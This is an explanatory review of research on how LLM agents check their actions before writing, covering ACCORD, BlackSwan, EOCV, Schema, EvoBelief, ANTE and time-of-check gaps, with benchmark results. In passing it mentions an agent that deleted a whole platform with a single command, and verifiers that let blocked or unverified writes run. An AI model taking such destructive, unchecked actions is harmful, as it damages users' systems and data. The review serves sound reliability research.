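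Each task has unit tests, small programs that inspect the result. The agent must pass all of them, so it can fail by changing something it should have left alone. The test tasks come in a normal split of 168 and a harder "challenge" split of 417, which requires apps that never appear in the training tasks. All AppWorld scores in this section are the percentage of tasks completed.

To learn why agents fail, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) first studied 30 failed runs from AppWorld and 30 from ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, in *ACCORD*. All the runs used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini in a plain ReAct loop. In AppWorld, the agent never gathered the information it needed in 11 cases, and it saw the information but ignored it in 10. The other nine had different causes, such as faulty logic. In ALFWorld, the agent did not gather the information in eight cases and ignored it in 20.

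One agent sometimes acted on hallucinated beliefs instead of checking the facts. When it had to delete a payment card from all the apps that stored it, it deleted the card from one app and assumed that no other app had it. In other cases, it found the right note or document but wrote code to process it without reading it first.

The counts are rough. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, labelled the AppWorld failures, and a script labelled the ALFWorld ones. The script labelled a failure "ignored" whenever the agent had seen the object it needed but hadn't picked it up, or had picked it up but hadn't cleaned, heated or delivered it as the task required. An agent that planned badly or ran out of steps would get the same label, so the count of 20 may be too high. Still, if even some of those labels are right, a verifier that only runs new probes will miss many errors, because the fact that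 would reveal the error is already in the agent's context.

### How ACCORD intercepts a write

Jiang and colleagues built ACCORD to deal with both problems. It adds a second agent, called the grounding agent, meant to tie each write to evidence from the environment. AppWorld's APIs are labelled by type, so an ordinary program can recognise a write without calling a model. When the main agent proposes a write, the program pauses it and gives the grounding agent the proposed code, the task and the record of everything so far.

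The grounding agent quotes each requirement in the task, such as a recipient or an amount, word for word and looks for evidence that the code meets it. It also looks for guesses, such as which of two people called John the user meant. It starts with the existing record, where it may find something the main agent overlooked, and then runs read-only code to fill any gaps.

If the grounding agent approves, the write runs. If it rejects, the program removes the attempt from the main agent's record, adds the evidence, and lets the main agent try again. Jiang and colleagues tell the grounding agent to pass on observations, not opinions, so that the main agent corrects itself against facts. The grounding agent also approves when the evidence is inconclusive, and the program stops blocking writes after a set number of rejections.

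Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the items on an emailed checklist, but the shopping cart already contains three other things from earlier browsing. If the agent places the order without checking the cart, it will buy those too. Neither the request nor the checklist mentions them, and the order would go through without an error. Checking the cart just before the purchase is enough to prevent the mistake.

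ACCORD raised GPT-5-mini's score on the challenge split from 42.0% to 62.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 73.4% to 84.2%, and the open model Qwen3.5-27B from 63.1% to 69.8%. (The paper's introduction credits Qwen with a gain of 16.1 points on this split, but in the results table that number belongs to a different measure on the normal split.)

In ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B each solved eight more of the 109 tasks with ACCORD, a gain of 7.4 points, and a smaller Qwen model also solved eight more. Before each action, the grounding agent in this version lists facts from the record and from its own probes, such as where the main agent is, what it is carrying and which places it hasn't looked in. The main agent then chooses its action again, without a verdict from the grounding agent. Evidence at the right moment can evidently help even without approval or rejection of the action.

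Asking the model to reconsider without new evidence did not help. Jiang and colleagues also tried Self-Refine, a method in which the model criticises and revises each proposed write before it runs. GPT-5-mini scored 60.1% on the normal split with this method and 63.7% without it. The difference is only six tasks, but the model also did worse with Self-Refine on the challenge split and in ALFWorld, where it solved 68 tasks with the method and 77 without. In the transcripts, the model often confidently rejected actions because of false assumptions it had made about the environment.

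### Looking early or looking just before the write

If agents lack information, a designer could have them collect it all at the start. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) proposes that an agent explore its environment before it receives any task and write a summary to use later. Jiang and colleagues tested a much simpler form of this idea, an instruction in the prompt to survey the environment before making any write. They also tested an instruction to read the actual content of things instead of assuming it. These are GPT-5-mini's scores:

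| Version | Normal split | Challenge split |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 63.7% | 42.0% |
| Told to survey first | 61.9% | not given |
| Told to read actual content | 69.6% | 54.2% |
| Both instructions | 72.0% | 60.4% |
| Both instructions and the grounding agent | 78.0% | 62.6% |

On its own, the early survey was slightly harmful. Jiang and colleagues explain that an agent doesn't yet know which writes it will make, so it can't tell which facts to collect. A fact it does collect may be many steps back by the time the agent needs it. Their result is evidence against a general survey at the start, but a single line in a prompt is not a fair test of the longer exploration that *Look Before You Leap* describes.

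The grounding agent produced only part of the improvement in the table. On the challenge split, the two instructions account for 18.4 of the 20.6 points gained. Intercepting each write added the other 2.2 points, or about nine of the 417 tasks, compared with 6 points on the normal split. So for this model, most of the improvement on the harder tasks came from telling the agent to look at things, which takes far less compute than adding a second agent.

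There is better evidence for aiming probes at the next action in the experiments by Song and Cai. Their agent, EnvProbe, works in small simulated worlds where facts can change while it works. Each probe reveals one fact and uses up one step. Before every action, the agent gives each of its beliefs a score:

priority = importance to the task + relevance to the proposed action + time since last check + stated uncertainty

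If the highest score is above a threshold and the agent has probes left, it checks that belief and plans again. Otherwise it acts.

Song and Cai compared EnvProbe with an agent that was allowed the same number of probes but made them at regular intervals. In a world of tools that depend on one another, 43.1% of EnvProbe's beliefs were right at the end, against 31.3% for regular probing. When they removed the term for relevance to the proposed action, EnvProbe's accuracy fell to 31.0%, about the same as regular probing. They used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and more than half of its beliefs were wrong even with the full version of EnvProbe.

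More accurate beliefs also didn't guarantee more finished tasks. One variant of the scoring rule raised accuracy to 48.8% but cut the share of tasks completed from 20.5% to 8.2%. Every probe took up a step the agent could have used for the task.

### Why a wrong action can pass every check

An agent can check facts at the right moment and still miss the one that matters. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms the amount on the bill and the names on the invitation, and both are correct. But it misses a message from a guest who cancelled, so it charges that guest for a dinner they didn't attend.

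An agent chooses what to check using the same understanding of the task that it uses to choose the action, so a misunderstanding can affect both. An agent that takes "invited" to mean "attended" will check the invitation, find the names it expects, and stop without reading the messages.

Oh and colleagues propose that the agent look for evidence that the action is wrong. They take the idea from the philosopher Karl Popper. No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but a single black swan refutes the claim. They named their method BlackSwan after this example.

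Language models don't readily look for evidence that could prove them wrong. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Failing to Falsify* with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, which they could work out by proposing other triples. Someone who guessed "even numbers going up by two" might test 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" each time. The real rule was any three increasing numbers, so testing 1, 2, 3 would have shown that the guess was wrong.

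Jhaveri and colleagues gave puzzles of this type to eight models. They tested three of them both with and without extended reasoning, where a model writes out its thinking at length before it answers, making eleven setups in total. In every setup, the model proposed more triples that fitted its guess than triples that broke it, with about one to seven that broke it for every ten that fitted. Prompts that encouraged the models to consider counterexamples or opposites raised the average share of rules found from 42% to 56% in the six setups with extended reasoning. Results in the other five were mixed.

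Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that choosing tests that fit a guess is not always a sign of bias. Suppose the guess is "increasing even numbers" and the real rule is "even numbers going up by two". The triple 2, 8, 20 fits the guess, and the answer "no" refutes it. A lookup made to confirm an action can also refute it. Looking up the dinner bill would have exposed a wrong amount, and ACCORD's grounding agent rejects writes that a lookup contradicts. Asking how the action could be wrong is useful because it may lead the agent to a lookup it would not otherwise have considered, such as searching the messages for cancellations.

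### Expect, suspect and test

BlackSwan makes the agent go through three steps for each write. In the "expect" step, the model predicts what that write alone will accomplish, so that it doesn't mistake unfinished parts of the task for faults in the action.

In the "suspect" step, the model lists up to five ways the prediction could be false. The prompt suggests several possibilities: the code might act on the wrong object, miss some objects, use a wrong value, leave out something the user asked for, or overlook something already in the environment, such as an item in a cart. The model must connect each suspicion to a particular part of the code or task, and a probe must be able to settle it. These conditions are meant to exclude vague worries that could apply to any action.

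In the "test" step, the model searches its record and runs probes, then marks each suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or, if no available evidence can settle it before the write runs, deferred. One confirmed suspicion blocks the write, and the agent sees the evidence when it drafts a replacement. Deferred suspicions don't block the write. When the agent proposes to end the task, the model instead lists parts of the task that may still be undone.

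The model must list all its concerns before it runs any probes. Oh and colleagues argue that a model which raises and checks concerns at the same time tends to raise only those that look easy to settle. They compare their rule to preregistration in science, where researchers commit to their hypotheses before collecting data. A fixed list also prevents the model from quietly dropping an awkward concern, because it must give a verdict on each one.

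In one AppWorld task, a user has an alarm for every work meeting and wants the agent to disable the alarms for meetings that colleagues cancelled by email. Oh et al. ran Qwen3.5-27B on this task with ACCORD and with BlackSwan. Both agents searched the mail for "cancel meeting" and found two cancellations. The search missed a third, in which a colleague had written "Cannot make it" under the subject line "Skip this time?"

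ACCORD's grounding agent checked for missed messages by searching for "cancel", which repeated the error of the first search. It found the same two cancellations and approved the agent's request to end the task. With BlackSwan, the model searched for other wording someone might have used to cancel, such as "postpone" and "cannot make". It found the third message and disabled all three alarms.

Another task asked whether the user had recently returned a crescent wrench to Amazon. Both agents searched the product names for "crescent wrench", found nothing, and proposed to answer no. ACCORD's grounding agent then found a returned "Craftsman 8-Inch Adjustable Wrench" but still approved the answer because the name didn't contain "crescent". BlackSwan's model raised the possibility that this was a crescent wrench under another name, looked it up, and found that the shop listed it as one. Oh and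 colleagues chose these two cases to illustrate their method, so they don't show how often it succeeds.

### How well refutation works

On the challenge split, Qwen3.5-27B completed 84.7% of tasks with BlackSwan and 58.4% with plain ReAct. Jiang and colleagues reported 69.8% for ACCORD with the same model. Oh and colleagues found no published code for ACCORD, so they rebuilt it from the paper. Their version scored 63.5% with one worked example in the prompt and 71.9% with three. BlackSwan's lead over ACCORD is between 13 and 21 percentage points, depending on which ACCORD score is the fairest comparison.

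Extended reasoning made little difference to BlackSwan, which scored 81.5% without it. None of the rival methods scored that high even with extended reasoning. Oh and colleagues also tested ACE, which gives the agent a playbook of strategies and common mistakes drawn from training tasks. ACE reached 65.5% with extended reasoning. A playbook written in advance can include a reminder to look for cancellations, but it can't include the message that this user's colleague sent.

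The table gives results with extended reasoning on the challenge split for all five models that Oh and colleagues tested. The numbers in brackets are costs relative to plain ReAct, with all tokens priced at the same rate.

| Model | ReAct | ACCORD (rebuilt) | BlackSwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.4% | 63.5% (2.7×) | 84.7% (9.4×) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.0% | 63.1% (2.3×) | 73.9% (5.8×) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 77.5% | 76.7% (1.9×) | 83.5% (8.9×) |
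| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.8% | 13.7% (1.9×) | 34.8% (3.2×) |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.2% | 8.6% (1.8×) | 27.6% (2.3×) |

ACCORD scored lower than plain ReAct on three of the five models. The gap on GLM-5.3-Flash was less than one point, and every model except Qwen3.5-27B was run only once, so that gap could be due to chance. But Qwen3-4B also did worse with ACCORD on the normal split, by 8.3 points. Oh and colleagues used the same model for both agents, and a weak model may make a poor verifier.

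BlackSwan improved every model. It also raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate in WebShop, a simulated online store, from 38.1% to 50.8%. The model had little room to improve in ALFWorld, because it already solved 98.8% of those tasks with plain ReAct. Jiang and colleagues had measured 80.7% for the same model and loop in their own set-up. This gap is a reason to compare methods only within one set of experiments.

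The records of failed tasks suggest why BlackSwan did better than ACCORD. In 53% of ACCORD's failures, the verifier had made no probes in the app where the error was, compared with 11% of BlackSwan's. BlackSwan also left fewer required changes undone, 16.1 per 100 tasks against 24.9. A verifier that examines proposed writes can't examine one that was never proposed, so this improvement probably comes from the extra question at the end of each task, when the model has to consider what it may have left out.

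### What the gain comes from

Oh and colleagues tried to separate two features of BlackSwan. One is whether the verifier asks how the action could be wrong or what must be true for it to be right. The other is whether the model writes out its points before testing or forms them silently as it goes. They tested all four combinations on the challenge split with Qwen3.5-27B, without extended reasoning:

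| | Written down first | Formed while testing |
|---|---|---|
| How could it be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for refutation rather than confirmation added 5.6 points when the model wrote its suspicions down first, but only 0.1 when it didn't. Writing them down added 8.9 points when the model looked for refutation and 3.4 when it looked for confirmation. Merely telling a verifier to "try to find what's wrong" will therefore probably help little. The 5.6-point estimate is somewhat uncertain, because scores varied with a standard deviation of 2.9 points across three runs of the full method without extended reasoning.

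All four versions beat plain ReAct, which scored 48.0% without extended reasoning. The weakest gained 24.6 points, about three-quarters of what the best one gained, so most of the improvement must come from something the four have in common. An obvious candidate is that each makes the model gather evidence about a write before running it, as ACCORD does. But BlackSwan has other features that could help, such as requiring the agent to read an API's documentation before calling it, and the experiment doesn't measure their effects.

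The experiment also doesn't measure the value of the prediction. No version leaves out the "expect" step, so the model might do just as well if it went directly from the proposed code to a list of suspicions. The step is meant to give the model a clear claim to challenge with those suspicions. It seems to be the part of BlackSwan closest to predictive processing, although Oh and colleagues took their inspiration from Popper, and the model never compares its prediction with the result after the write has run.

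### When it is worth the expense

Oh and colleagues found that BlackSwan used 1.5 to 9.4 times as many tokens as plain ReAct on Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3-4B and MiniMax M2.7. The range is wide partly because they counted tokens in two ways, once with only the text the model generated and once including the text it read. With Qwen3.5-27B, BlackSwan completed 26 more tasks per 100, but the average price of a task rose from about 5 cents to 45 cents. That is an extra $40 per 100 tasks, or about $1.50 for each additional success.

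GLM-5.3-Flash already scored much higher without checking, so it had less to gain. At the same token prices, BlackSwan added $32 per 100 tasks and completed six more, or over $5 per additional task completed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a failure would cost. BlackSwan and ACCORD both test every write, regardless of how much damage a mistake would do. A designer could use the loss rule to decide which writes to test and BlackSwan to test them, but the agent would then rely on its own probabilities again.

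Refutation also can't settle what an ambiguous instruction means. If a user asks an agent to "send the report to Sam" and knows two people called Sam, the agent may find no evidence against either one. Oh and colleagues warn that the model may raise the same suspicion about each new draft, which uses more computation without resolving the ambiguity. The program allows three redrafts, then runs the last one even if the test has blocked it. The prompt also tells the model to defer a suspicion that merely interprets the user's words differently, and a deferred suspicion doesn't stop a write. In both cases, the agent can end up acting on a guess. Oh and colleagues suggest that the agent treat a recurring suspicion as a sign of ambiguity and ask the user.

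## The case for predicting outcomes and comparing them during execution

BlackSwan makes an agent predict what a write will do, but never compares the prediction with the result. Other designs use that comparison as their main check. Their agents predict the result of each action, act, and then stop or change the plan if what they observe differs from the prediction.

An agent already reads the result of each action, so it can compare that result with its prediction at every step without gathering extra evidence. A mismatch also shows what the agent got wrong, as a prediction error does in the brain, so the agent can improve its picture of the world and predict better next time.

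### Stopping a plan when a step goes wrong

In its simplest form, predicting outcomes and comparing them during execution is a way to save money. A ReAct agent calls the language model for every action, and each call processes the whole context. An agent can save tokens by planning several actions in one call, but it then plans the later actions without seeing the results of the earlier ones. *As Expected?* (Zhu, Che et al., 2026) gives an example from a simulated science laboratory. An agent plans to put a glass cup in an oven, switch the oven on, and wait. The oven door is closed, so the cup stays outside, but the agent switches the oven on and waits anyway.

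Their method, expectation-observation consistency verification (EOCV), lets the model plan up to five actions at once and requires it to write a short description of the result it expects from each. After each action, a program compares the description with the observation. If both are text, it converts them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how similar the lists are. If the similarity is above 0.6, the next action runs without another call to the planning model. Otherwise, the program discards the remaining actions and the model plans again from the latest observation. If the observation is an image, a vision model judges whether it fits the description. In the oven example, the model had expected the cup to move, so the program stopped the plan when it didn't.

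Zhu and colleagues tested EOCV on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (the science laboratory), and EB-Habitat, a simulated household in which the agent sees images. The table gives average scores out of 100 and price-weighted token use relative to an agent that plans one action at a time.

| Agent | ALFWorld | Tokens | ScienceWorld | Tokens | EB-Habitat | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action per call | 88.8 | 1.00× | 89.4 | 1.00× | 66.9 | 1.00× |
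| Several actions, no comparison | 83.6 | 0.57× | 82.6 | 0.41× | 56.6 | 0.38× |
| EOCV | 88.6 | 0.65× | 88.9 | 0.69× | 67.8 | 0.71× |

Across 28 combinations of benchmark, model and planning method, EOCV scored 0.05 points higher on average than the step-by-step agent, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to +0.43. Many combinations share tasks and models, so the true uncertainty may be larger, but there is no sign that EOCV makes agents much worse.

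Planning in batches saves tokens, and the comparison uses up some of those savings. With the model DeepSeek-V3.2 on ALFWorld, the batch agent solved 121 of 134 tasks with 1.73 million tokens. EOCV solved 127 with 2.45 million, and the step-by-step agent solved the same number with 3.79 million.

Zhu and colleagues tested a batch agent that replanned only when the environment reported a failure. EOCV outscored it by 3.7 points on ALFWorld and 5.2 points on ScienceWorld, with one model tested on each.

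EOCV makes no forecast for actions that mainly gather information, such as looking around or opening a drawer, which made up about 60% of all actions. The agent can't know what it will find, so after such an action the program also discards any planned step that does more than gather information. When Zhu and colleagues made the agent forecast these results too, it didn't solve more ALFWorld tasks, and its token use rose to 3.96 million, more than the step-by-step agent used.

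The comparison can be wrong. Two graduate students labelled 300 pairs of expectations and observations from each benchmark. The text comparison made no errors on the ALFWorld sample, where the environment returns stock phrases that a model can predict almost word for word. Images were harder to compare, and the vision model judged 87% of the failed actions correctly but only 65% of the actions that ran successfully. Zhu and colleagues explain that a failed action leaves the scene unchanged, which is easy to see, while after a successful one the model has to work out whether the right thing changed. This kind of comparison is therefore weakest at detecting actions that run without error but do something unintended.

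Even a perfect comparison of predicted and actual outcomes can miss errors. Zhu and colleagues write that consistency "does not guarantee strategy correctness or prevent irreversible errors". For example, if an agent books a flight to the wrong city, the confirmation will match its prediction, so the comparison won't reveal the mistake.

### Letting a wrong prediction improve the model

EOCV drops a plan when the outcome doesn't match the prediction. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the mismatch to improve a lasting model of the environment. Its agent starts in an unfamiliar game without knowing the rules and writes its theory of them as a program that predicts the next observation from an observation and an action.

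The agent then repeats four steps:

1. It writes or revises the program.
2. The surrounding code replays every action taken so far and reports each one whose result the program gets wrong.
3. The agent searches inside the program for a plan, which uses up no moves in the real game.
4. The code executes the plan one action at a time and drops the rest at the first wrong prediction.

The replay guards against the common mistake of explaining the latest surprise in a way that contradicts earlier evidence. In one game, an agent without this step revised its program to fit the current level. The revised program correctly predicted 65.2% of the agent's whole history, down from 97.7% before the revision.

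Zeng and colleagues tested Schema on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that scores agents on how many levels they complete and how few actions they need compared with first-time human players. Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code, where it could also write programs and keep notes, and 99.2% with Schema. With Schema, it finished all the games using 57% as many actions as the human players.

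They also removed parts of Schema one at a time, using the older Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten longest games:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% |
| Rules written as prose, not as a program | 58.8% |
| No replay of past actions | 62.3% |
| No search for plans inside the program | 59.2% |
| No comparison during execution | 52.4% |

Removing the comparison did the most damage. In one game, the agent wrongly assumed it could reuse refuelling stations. It carried on for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction, went back to an empty station, and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of the actions taken without the comparison came after a prediction in the same plan had failed.

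Careful prediction can also save more than it costs. On DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules and few lives, GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort won 19 of 21 games with Schema and 11 without it, losing 34 lives with Schema and 96 without. At maximum effort, it won all 21 with Schema and 19 without. Averaged over all effort levels, tokens cost $3.40 per completed level with Schema and $4.00 without.

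A good program can stay useful for a long time. In MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms, the agent learned early that a player on ice keeps sliding until something stops them. About 25,000 actions later, it used this rule to plan a 38-step route across a new ice maze, and every step went as predicted.

These games suit the method unusually well because the same action in the same state always has the same result, and nobody else changes the game while the agent is thinking. Live business systems have other users who can change the data, so a program that predicted yesterday's records perfectly can be wrong today.

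### Rules that new evidence can overturn

An unexpected result can have several explanations. If a chemical decomposes when an agent heats it, the cause could be the temperature, the heating time or the container. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats forming an idea and allowing the agent to act on it as separate steps. The agent stores what it learns as rules of the form "if C holds, doing A will produce Y". It forms a rule when a prediction fails, or when it lacks a fact that would change its next action.

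A new rule can prompt an experiment, but it can't guide ordinary actions until it has enough support. In most of the tests, it needed support from at least two episodes and two different sets of objects, and at least one supporting case had to be free of the rule's influence. These requirements guard against repeated evidence from one faulty source, like the thermometer that always reads six degrees high. When a counterexample appears, the program narrows, suspends or retires the rule.

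Wang, Yuan and colleagues tested what happens when a rule stops being true. In a small grid world, an agent had 24 steps to unlock a door and lift a box in the next room. A blue key worked for the first 20 episodes and a green key for the next 20, but the agent was not told about the change. A red key matched the door's colour but never worked. The two main versions had another hidden rule, for example that the agent could lift the box only when the door was shut and its hands were empty.

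On layouts not used during development, EvoBelief solved 69.6% of the episodes in these two versions. An agent with the same language model but no learned rules solved 1.3%. In one run described in detail in the paper, the old door rule failed at the start of episodes 21 and 22. The agent succeeded again in episode 24, and in episode 26 an experiment confirmed the new rule about the green key. The agent learned that its belief was out of date by acting on it and failing, which is acceptable when a failure wastes only a few moves.

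When agents waited for surprises instead of running deliberate experiments, their success on the development layouts fell from 79.2% to 0.4%, because the important rules never got enough independent support. Requiring independent support made little difference by itself. Agents that could act on a rule after one supporting case solved 68.3% of the episodes, compared with 69.6% for the full method on the same layouts. The researchers report this as a null result, which makes sense in a deterministic world, where one clear observation may be enough.

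The method also helped in more familiar settings. In ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 66.4% of tasks with EvoBelief, 42.5% with the version without learned rules, and 35.1% with WorldEvolver, another system that learns from failed predictions. The lead was smaller when all the agents could look up past experiences. With GPT-5.4 in that setup, EvoBelief beat WorldEvolver by 4.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

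In a harder test, agents had to work out a physical law from their own measurements and use it to tune a reactor. EvoBelief succeeded in 10 of 12 cases at normal difficulty and 7 of 12 at higher difficulty, while none of the three competing agents succeeded in any. But EvoBelief learned by experimenting on the environment itself. Wang, Yuan and colleagues note that real experiments can be expensive or irreversible, and would need explicit risk limits or human approval.

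### Testing the check on deliberate failures

An agent that writes its own checks can build its own mistakes into them. *Predictive Code Worlds* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in simulated robots. A language model first represents the scene in code, with named facts such as how far a drawer is open, and then writes the program that controls the robot. Once that program works, the language model adds a prediction for each stage of the task. Each prediction specifies something to measure, the range expected after success, and the range expected after the most likely failure. A measurement outside both ranges counts as "unknown".

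In one task, the robot has to open a drawer and put a bowl inside. The first version of the check passed if the drawer was open by more than 5 cm. During development, the researchers' procedure deliberately pushed the drawer partly closed. This left it open by about 5.5 cm, which was too little for the bowl, but the check still passed. The model then raised the threshold to 10 cm. Without that push, the robot would have kept a check that passed even when the bowl didn't fit.

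The system therefore uses a check's "pass" or "fail" verdicts to control the robot only if that kind of verdict was reliable in development trials, which included deliberate faults such as dropping an object. Each kind needs at least five labelled cases. A "pass" must be right at least 90% of the time and a "fail" at least 80%. The standard for a pass is higher because a wrong "fail" only makes the robot repeat some work, while a wrong "pass" lets it continue after a stage that failed.

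The programs for six tasks contained 42 predictions, and ordinary trials supplied enough failures to approve the "fail" verdict of only one of them. Adding deliberate faults raised that number to 13. On new trials, approved "pass" verdicts agreed with the final outcome 96.6% of the time, compared with 70.6% for unapproved ones. Some of those disagreements may have come from later mistakes, but the gap is large. Running a check only on successful trials doesn't test whether it can recognise a failure. The same method should work for software agents. For instance, developers could break something in a test copy of a system to see whether the agent's check reports it.

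The predictions helped most when something went wrong. On 80 tasks without disturbances, a small open model succeeded 49.4% of the time when it wrote programs that called the robot's basic functions directly. Having it first write a model of the scene raised this to 78.2%, and adding the predictions raised it to 83.4%, so most of the improvement came from the scene model. Repeated self-improvement brought the score to 89.4%. An earlier system, ASPIRE, reached 63.8% with the same small model but 98.8% with the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5, so a strong model may need this help less.

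Wang, Mai and colleagues then disturbed six of the tasks. When they dropped or moved something during an operation, the predictions raised success from 69% to 80%. When they quietly undid a stage the robot had already confirmed, success rose from 11% to 29%, though the robot still failed in most of these cases. With the predictions switched off, the same programs succeeded only 14% of the time, so most of the gain came from the checks.

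The drawer example also shows that a program can check the same prediction after one action and before the next. The program measures the drawer after opening it and again just before placing the bowl. The second measurement is a probe before a write, and it detects whether the drawer has moved in the meantime.

### Training an agent to forecast

Prompts and outside programs produce the predictions in these systems. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) instead tra coding agent to forecast. Before each command, the agent writes a one-sentence summary of the situation and predicts whether a test will pass and whether the command will finish without an error. It also marks the forecast "trust" or "abstain". The command then runs, and ordinary code scores the forecast against the real result.

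The scoring rewards the agent for knowing when it is likely to be right. A correct trusted forecast earns α, and a wrong one loses γ. If the agent has probability p of being right, the expected reward for trusting is

pα − (1 − p)γ

Ge and colleagues choose a target accuracy q* and set the penalty for trusting a wrong forecast to γ = αq*/(1 − q*), where α is the reward for trusting a correct one. Trusting a forecast then has a positive expected reward only when its chance of being right, p, is greater than q*. With a target of 80% and a reward of 1, the penalty is 4, so trusting a forecast earns 0.5 on average if it has a 90% chance of being right and loses 0.5 if it has a 70% chance. Abstaining also carries a small fixed penalty, to discourage the agent from abstaining all the time. The training aims to reduce the overconfidence that undermines the loss rule.

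On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, the trained 32-billion-parameter model solved 57.2% of tasks, up from 25.0% for the original model. Most of that improvement came from ordinary training. A matched agent trained without forecasts solved 51.0%, and one that kept a written summary of past steps solved 52.4%. The forecasts and the training built on them therefore contributed an estimated five or six percentage points.

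During training, the share of correct forecasts rose from 44% to 69%, counting only steps in which the agent ran a test that gave a clear result. Nearly a third of the forecasts were still wrong at the end, so a coding agent that skipped its tests because it expected them to pass would often be mistaken.

Ge and colleagues also use forecasts to choose between actions. When the agent abstains or expects a failure, it drafts three alternatives, ranks them and the original action by their forecasts, and runs only the top-ranked one. This raised scores by 0.6 to 2.4 points across the three model sizes and used 31% more tokens at the smallest size. For two of the three sizes, the gain was no larger than the statistical uncertainty in the score without this step. Choosing the action with the best forecast can also favour the one the model is most overoptimistic about, because nothing outside the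 model has tested any of them yet.

### When a forecast can stand in for a probe

An agent can also choose an action by forecasting its outcome, which makes the forecast a check before acting. Several researchers want to use learned world models this way. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) argues that this is useful for agents that call tools, because each call can change parts of a system that the agent can't see directly. The agent could use the world model to predict what a call would do before making it.

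Predicting outcomes works best for questions about how software generally behaves, because a button in a familiar program does much the same thing each time and a model can learn from past examples what to expect. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) describes a model that predicts what a screen will look like after an action. The model was especially helpful for changes such as a menu opening or a dialog appearing, and it kept agents from repeating actions that led back to the same screen.

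General knowledge doesn't include facts about one particular system at one particular moment. A model could know everything about Terraform and still not know that an old state file had replaced the new one on Grigorev's computer. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) describes the general problem. The state of a realistic environment may be too large to fit into a prompt, so the simulator may lack the evidence that determines the next observation but will still predict one.

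*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) identifies other ways predictive models fail. Some predict a plausible future that barely depends on the proposed action, which makes them useless for judging that action. Others predict impossible events, most often in situations that were rare in their training data. Accidents also often happen in unusual situations, so predictions may be least reliable when an agent most needs them. Agents can also misuse a good simulator. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that many agents seldom used one even when it would have helped, and that they queried it poorly or misinterpreted its predictions.

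A forecast can reasonably replace a probe if the agent has already observed everything that determines the result, nothing else is likely to have changed it, and similar forecasts have been reliable. The ice maze met these conditions, but an agent that wants to know whether a colleague has renamed a file can't meet them and has to check.

The consequences of a mistake matter too. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a meeting room has a projector. A perfect check beforehand means a loss of 2. The agent could instead book the room, read the equipment list in the confirmation, and rebook if necessary at a loss of 5. A wrong booking that it fails to notice means a loss of 100. Write p for the chance that the agent is wrong, m for the chance that it misses the mismatch, r for the loss from correcting a mistake, L for the loss from an unnoticed one, and c for the loss from checking first. Acting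 first is better when

p × [(1 − m)r + mL] < c

If the agent notices every mismatch, acting first has an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 2 for checking first. The loss rises to 1.45 if the agent misses one mismatch in ten. If it misses two in ten, the loss is 2.4 and the agent should check first. If the agent is unsure which room its user wants, the confirmation won't help, as with the flight to the wrong city.

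When a write can't be undone, r is as large as L, and noticing the mistake afterwards saves nothing. Ge and colleagues warn that a bad edit can damage a code repository irreversibly before any signal arrives. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) recommends that an agent clicking through a graphical program compare the screen with its expectation after every action and investigate any mismatch. It recommends that an agent typing commands run read-only probes before it writes anything, since some commands delete data immediately and without confirmation. It warns that no level of confidence is enough on its own for those commands.

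Breaking a dangerous job into small steps can reduce the damage. An agent that deletes files one at a time and compares each result with its forecast might stop after losing one file it should have kept. Grigorev's agent removed a whole platform with a single command, so a loop like EOCV would have made its first comparison only after the command had finished.

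## The case for checks enforced outside the model

A check protects a system only if a failed check stops the write. In the designs that rely on a model's verdict, the verdict will sometimes be wrong, and actions can also go ahead without passing the check. ACCORD approves writes when the evidence is inconclusive, and BlackSwan can run a draft that its own test has blocked.

Some engineers therefore want ordinary code to control whether a write happens. In their designs, the agent can only propose a write. A separate program holds the access rights and carries out the write if a fixed condition is true. The model can't overrule this check, but the fact can still change between the check and the write. Preventing that requires doing both as a single operation.

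### The check-to-use gap

The check-to-use gap is the time between checking a fact and acting on it. Computer security researchers call the resulting fault "time of check to time of use" and were already studying it in file systems in the 1990s.

Suppose a fact changes at random, on average once in ten hours. The chance that it has changed t hours after a check is

1 − e^(−t/10)

After six minutes, the chance that the fact has changed is 1%. After a day, which a request for human approval can easily take, it is 91%. If an agent makes 100 writes, each relying on a different fact of this kind that it checked six minutes earlier, the chance that at least one of those facts has changed is 63%. Checking again just before each write reduces t, but the chance of a change is zero only if t is zero.

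Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for this flaw in 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, chat, travel and office tools. They judged that 56 could require an agent to read something and later act as if it had stayed the same. They tried three countermeasures on a GPT-4o agent. One rewrote the user's request to discourage risky plans. Another watched for risky pairs of tool calls and halted them. The third joined such pairs so the second call ran right after the first, with no reasoning in between.

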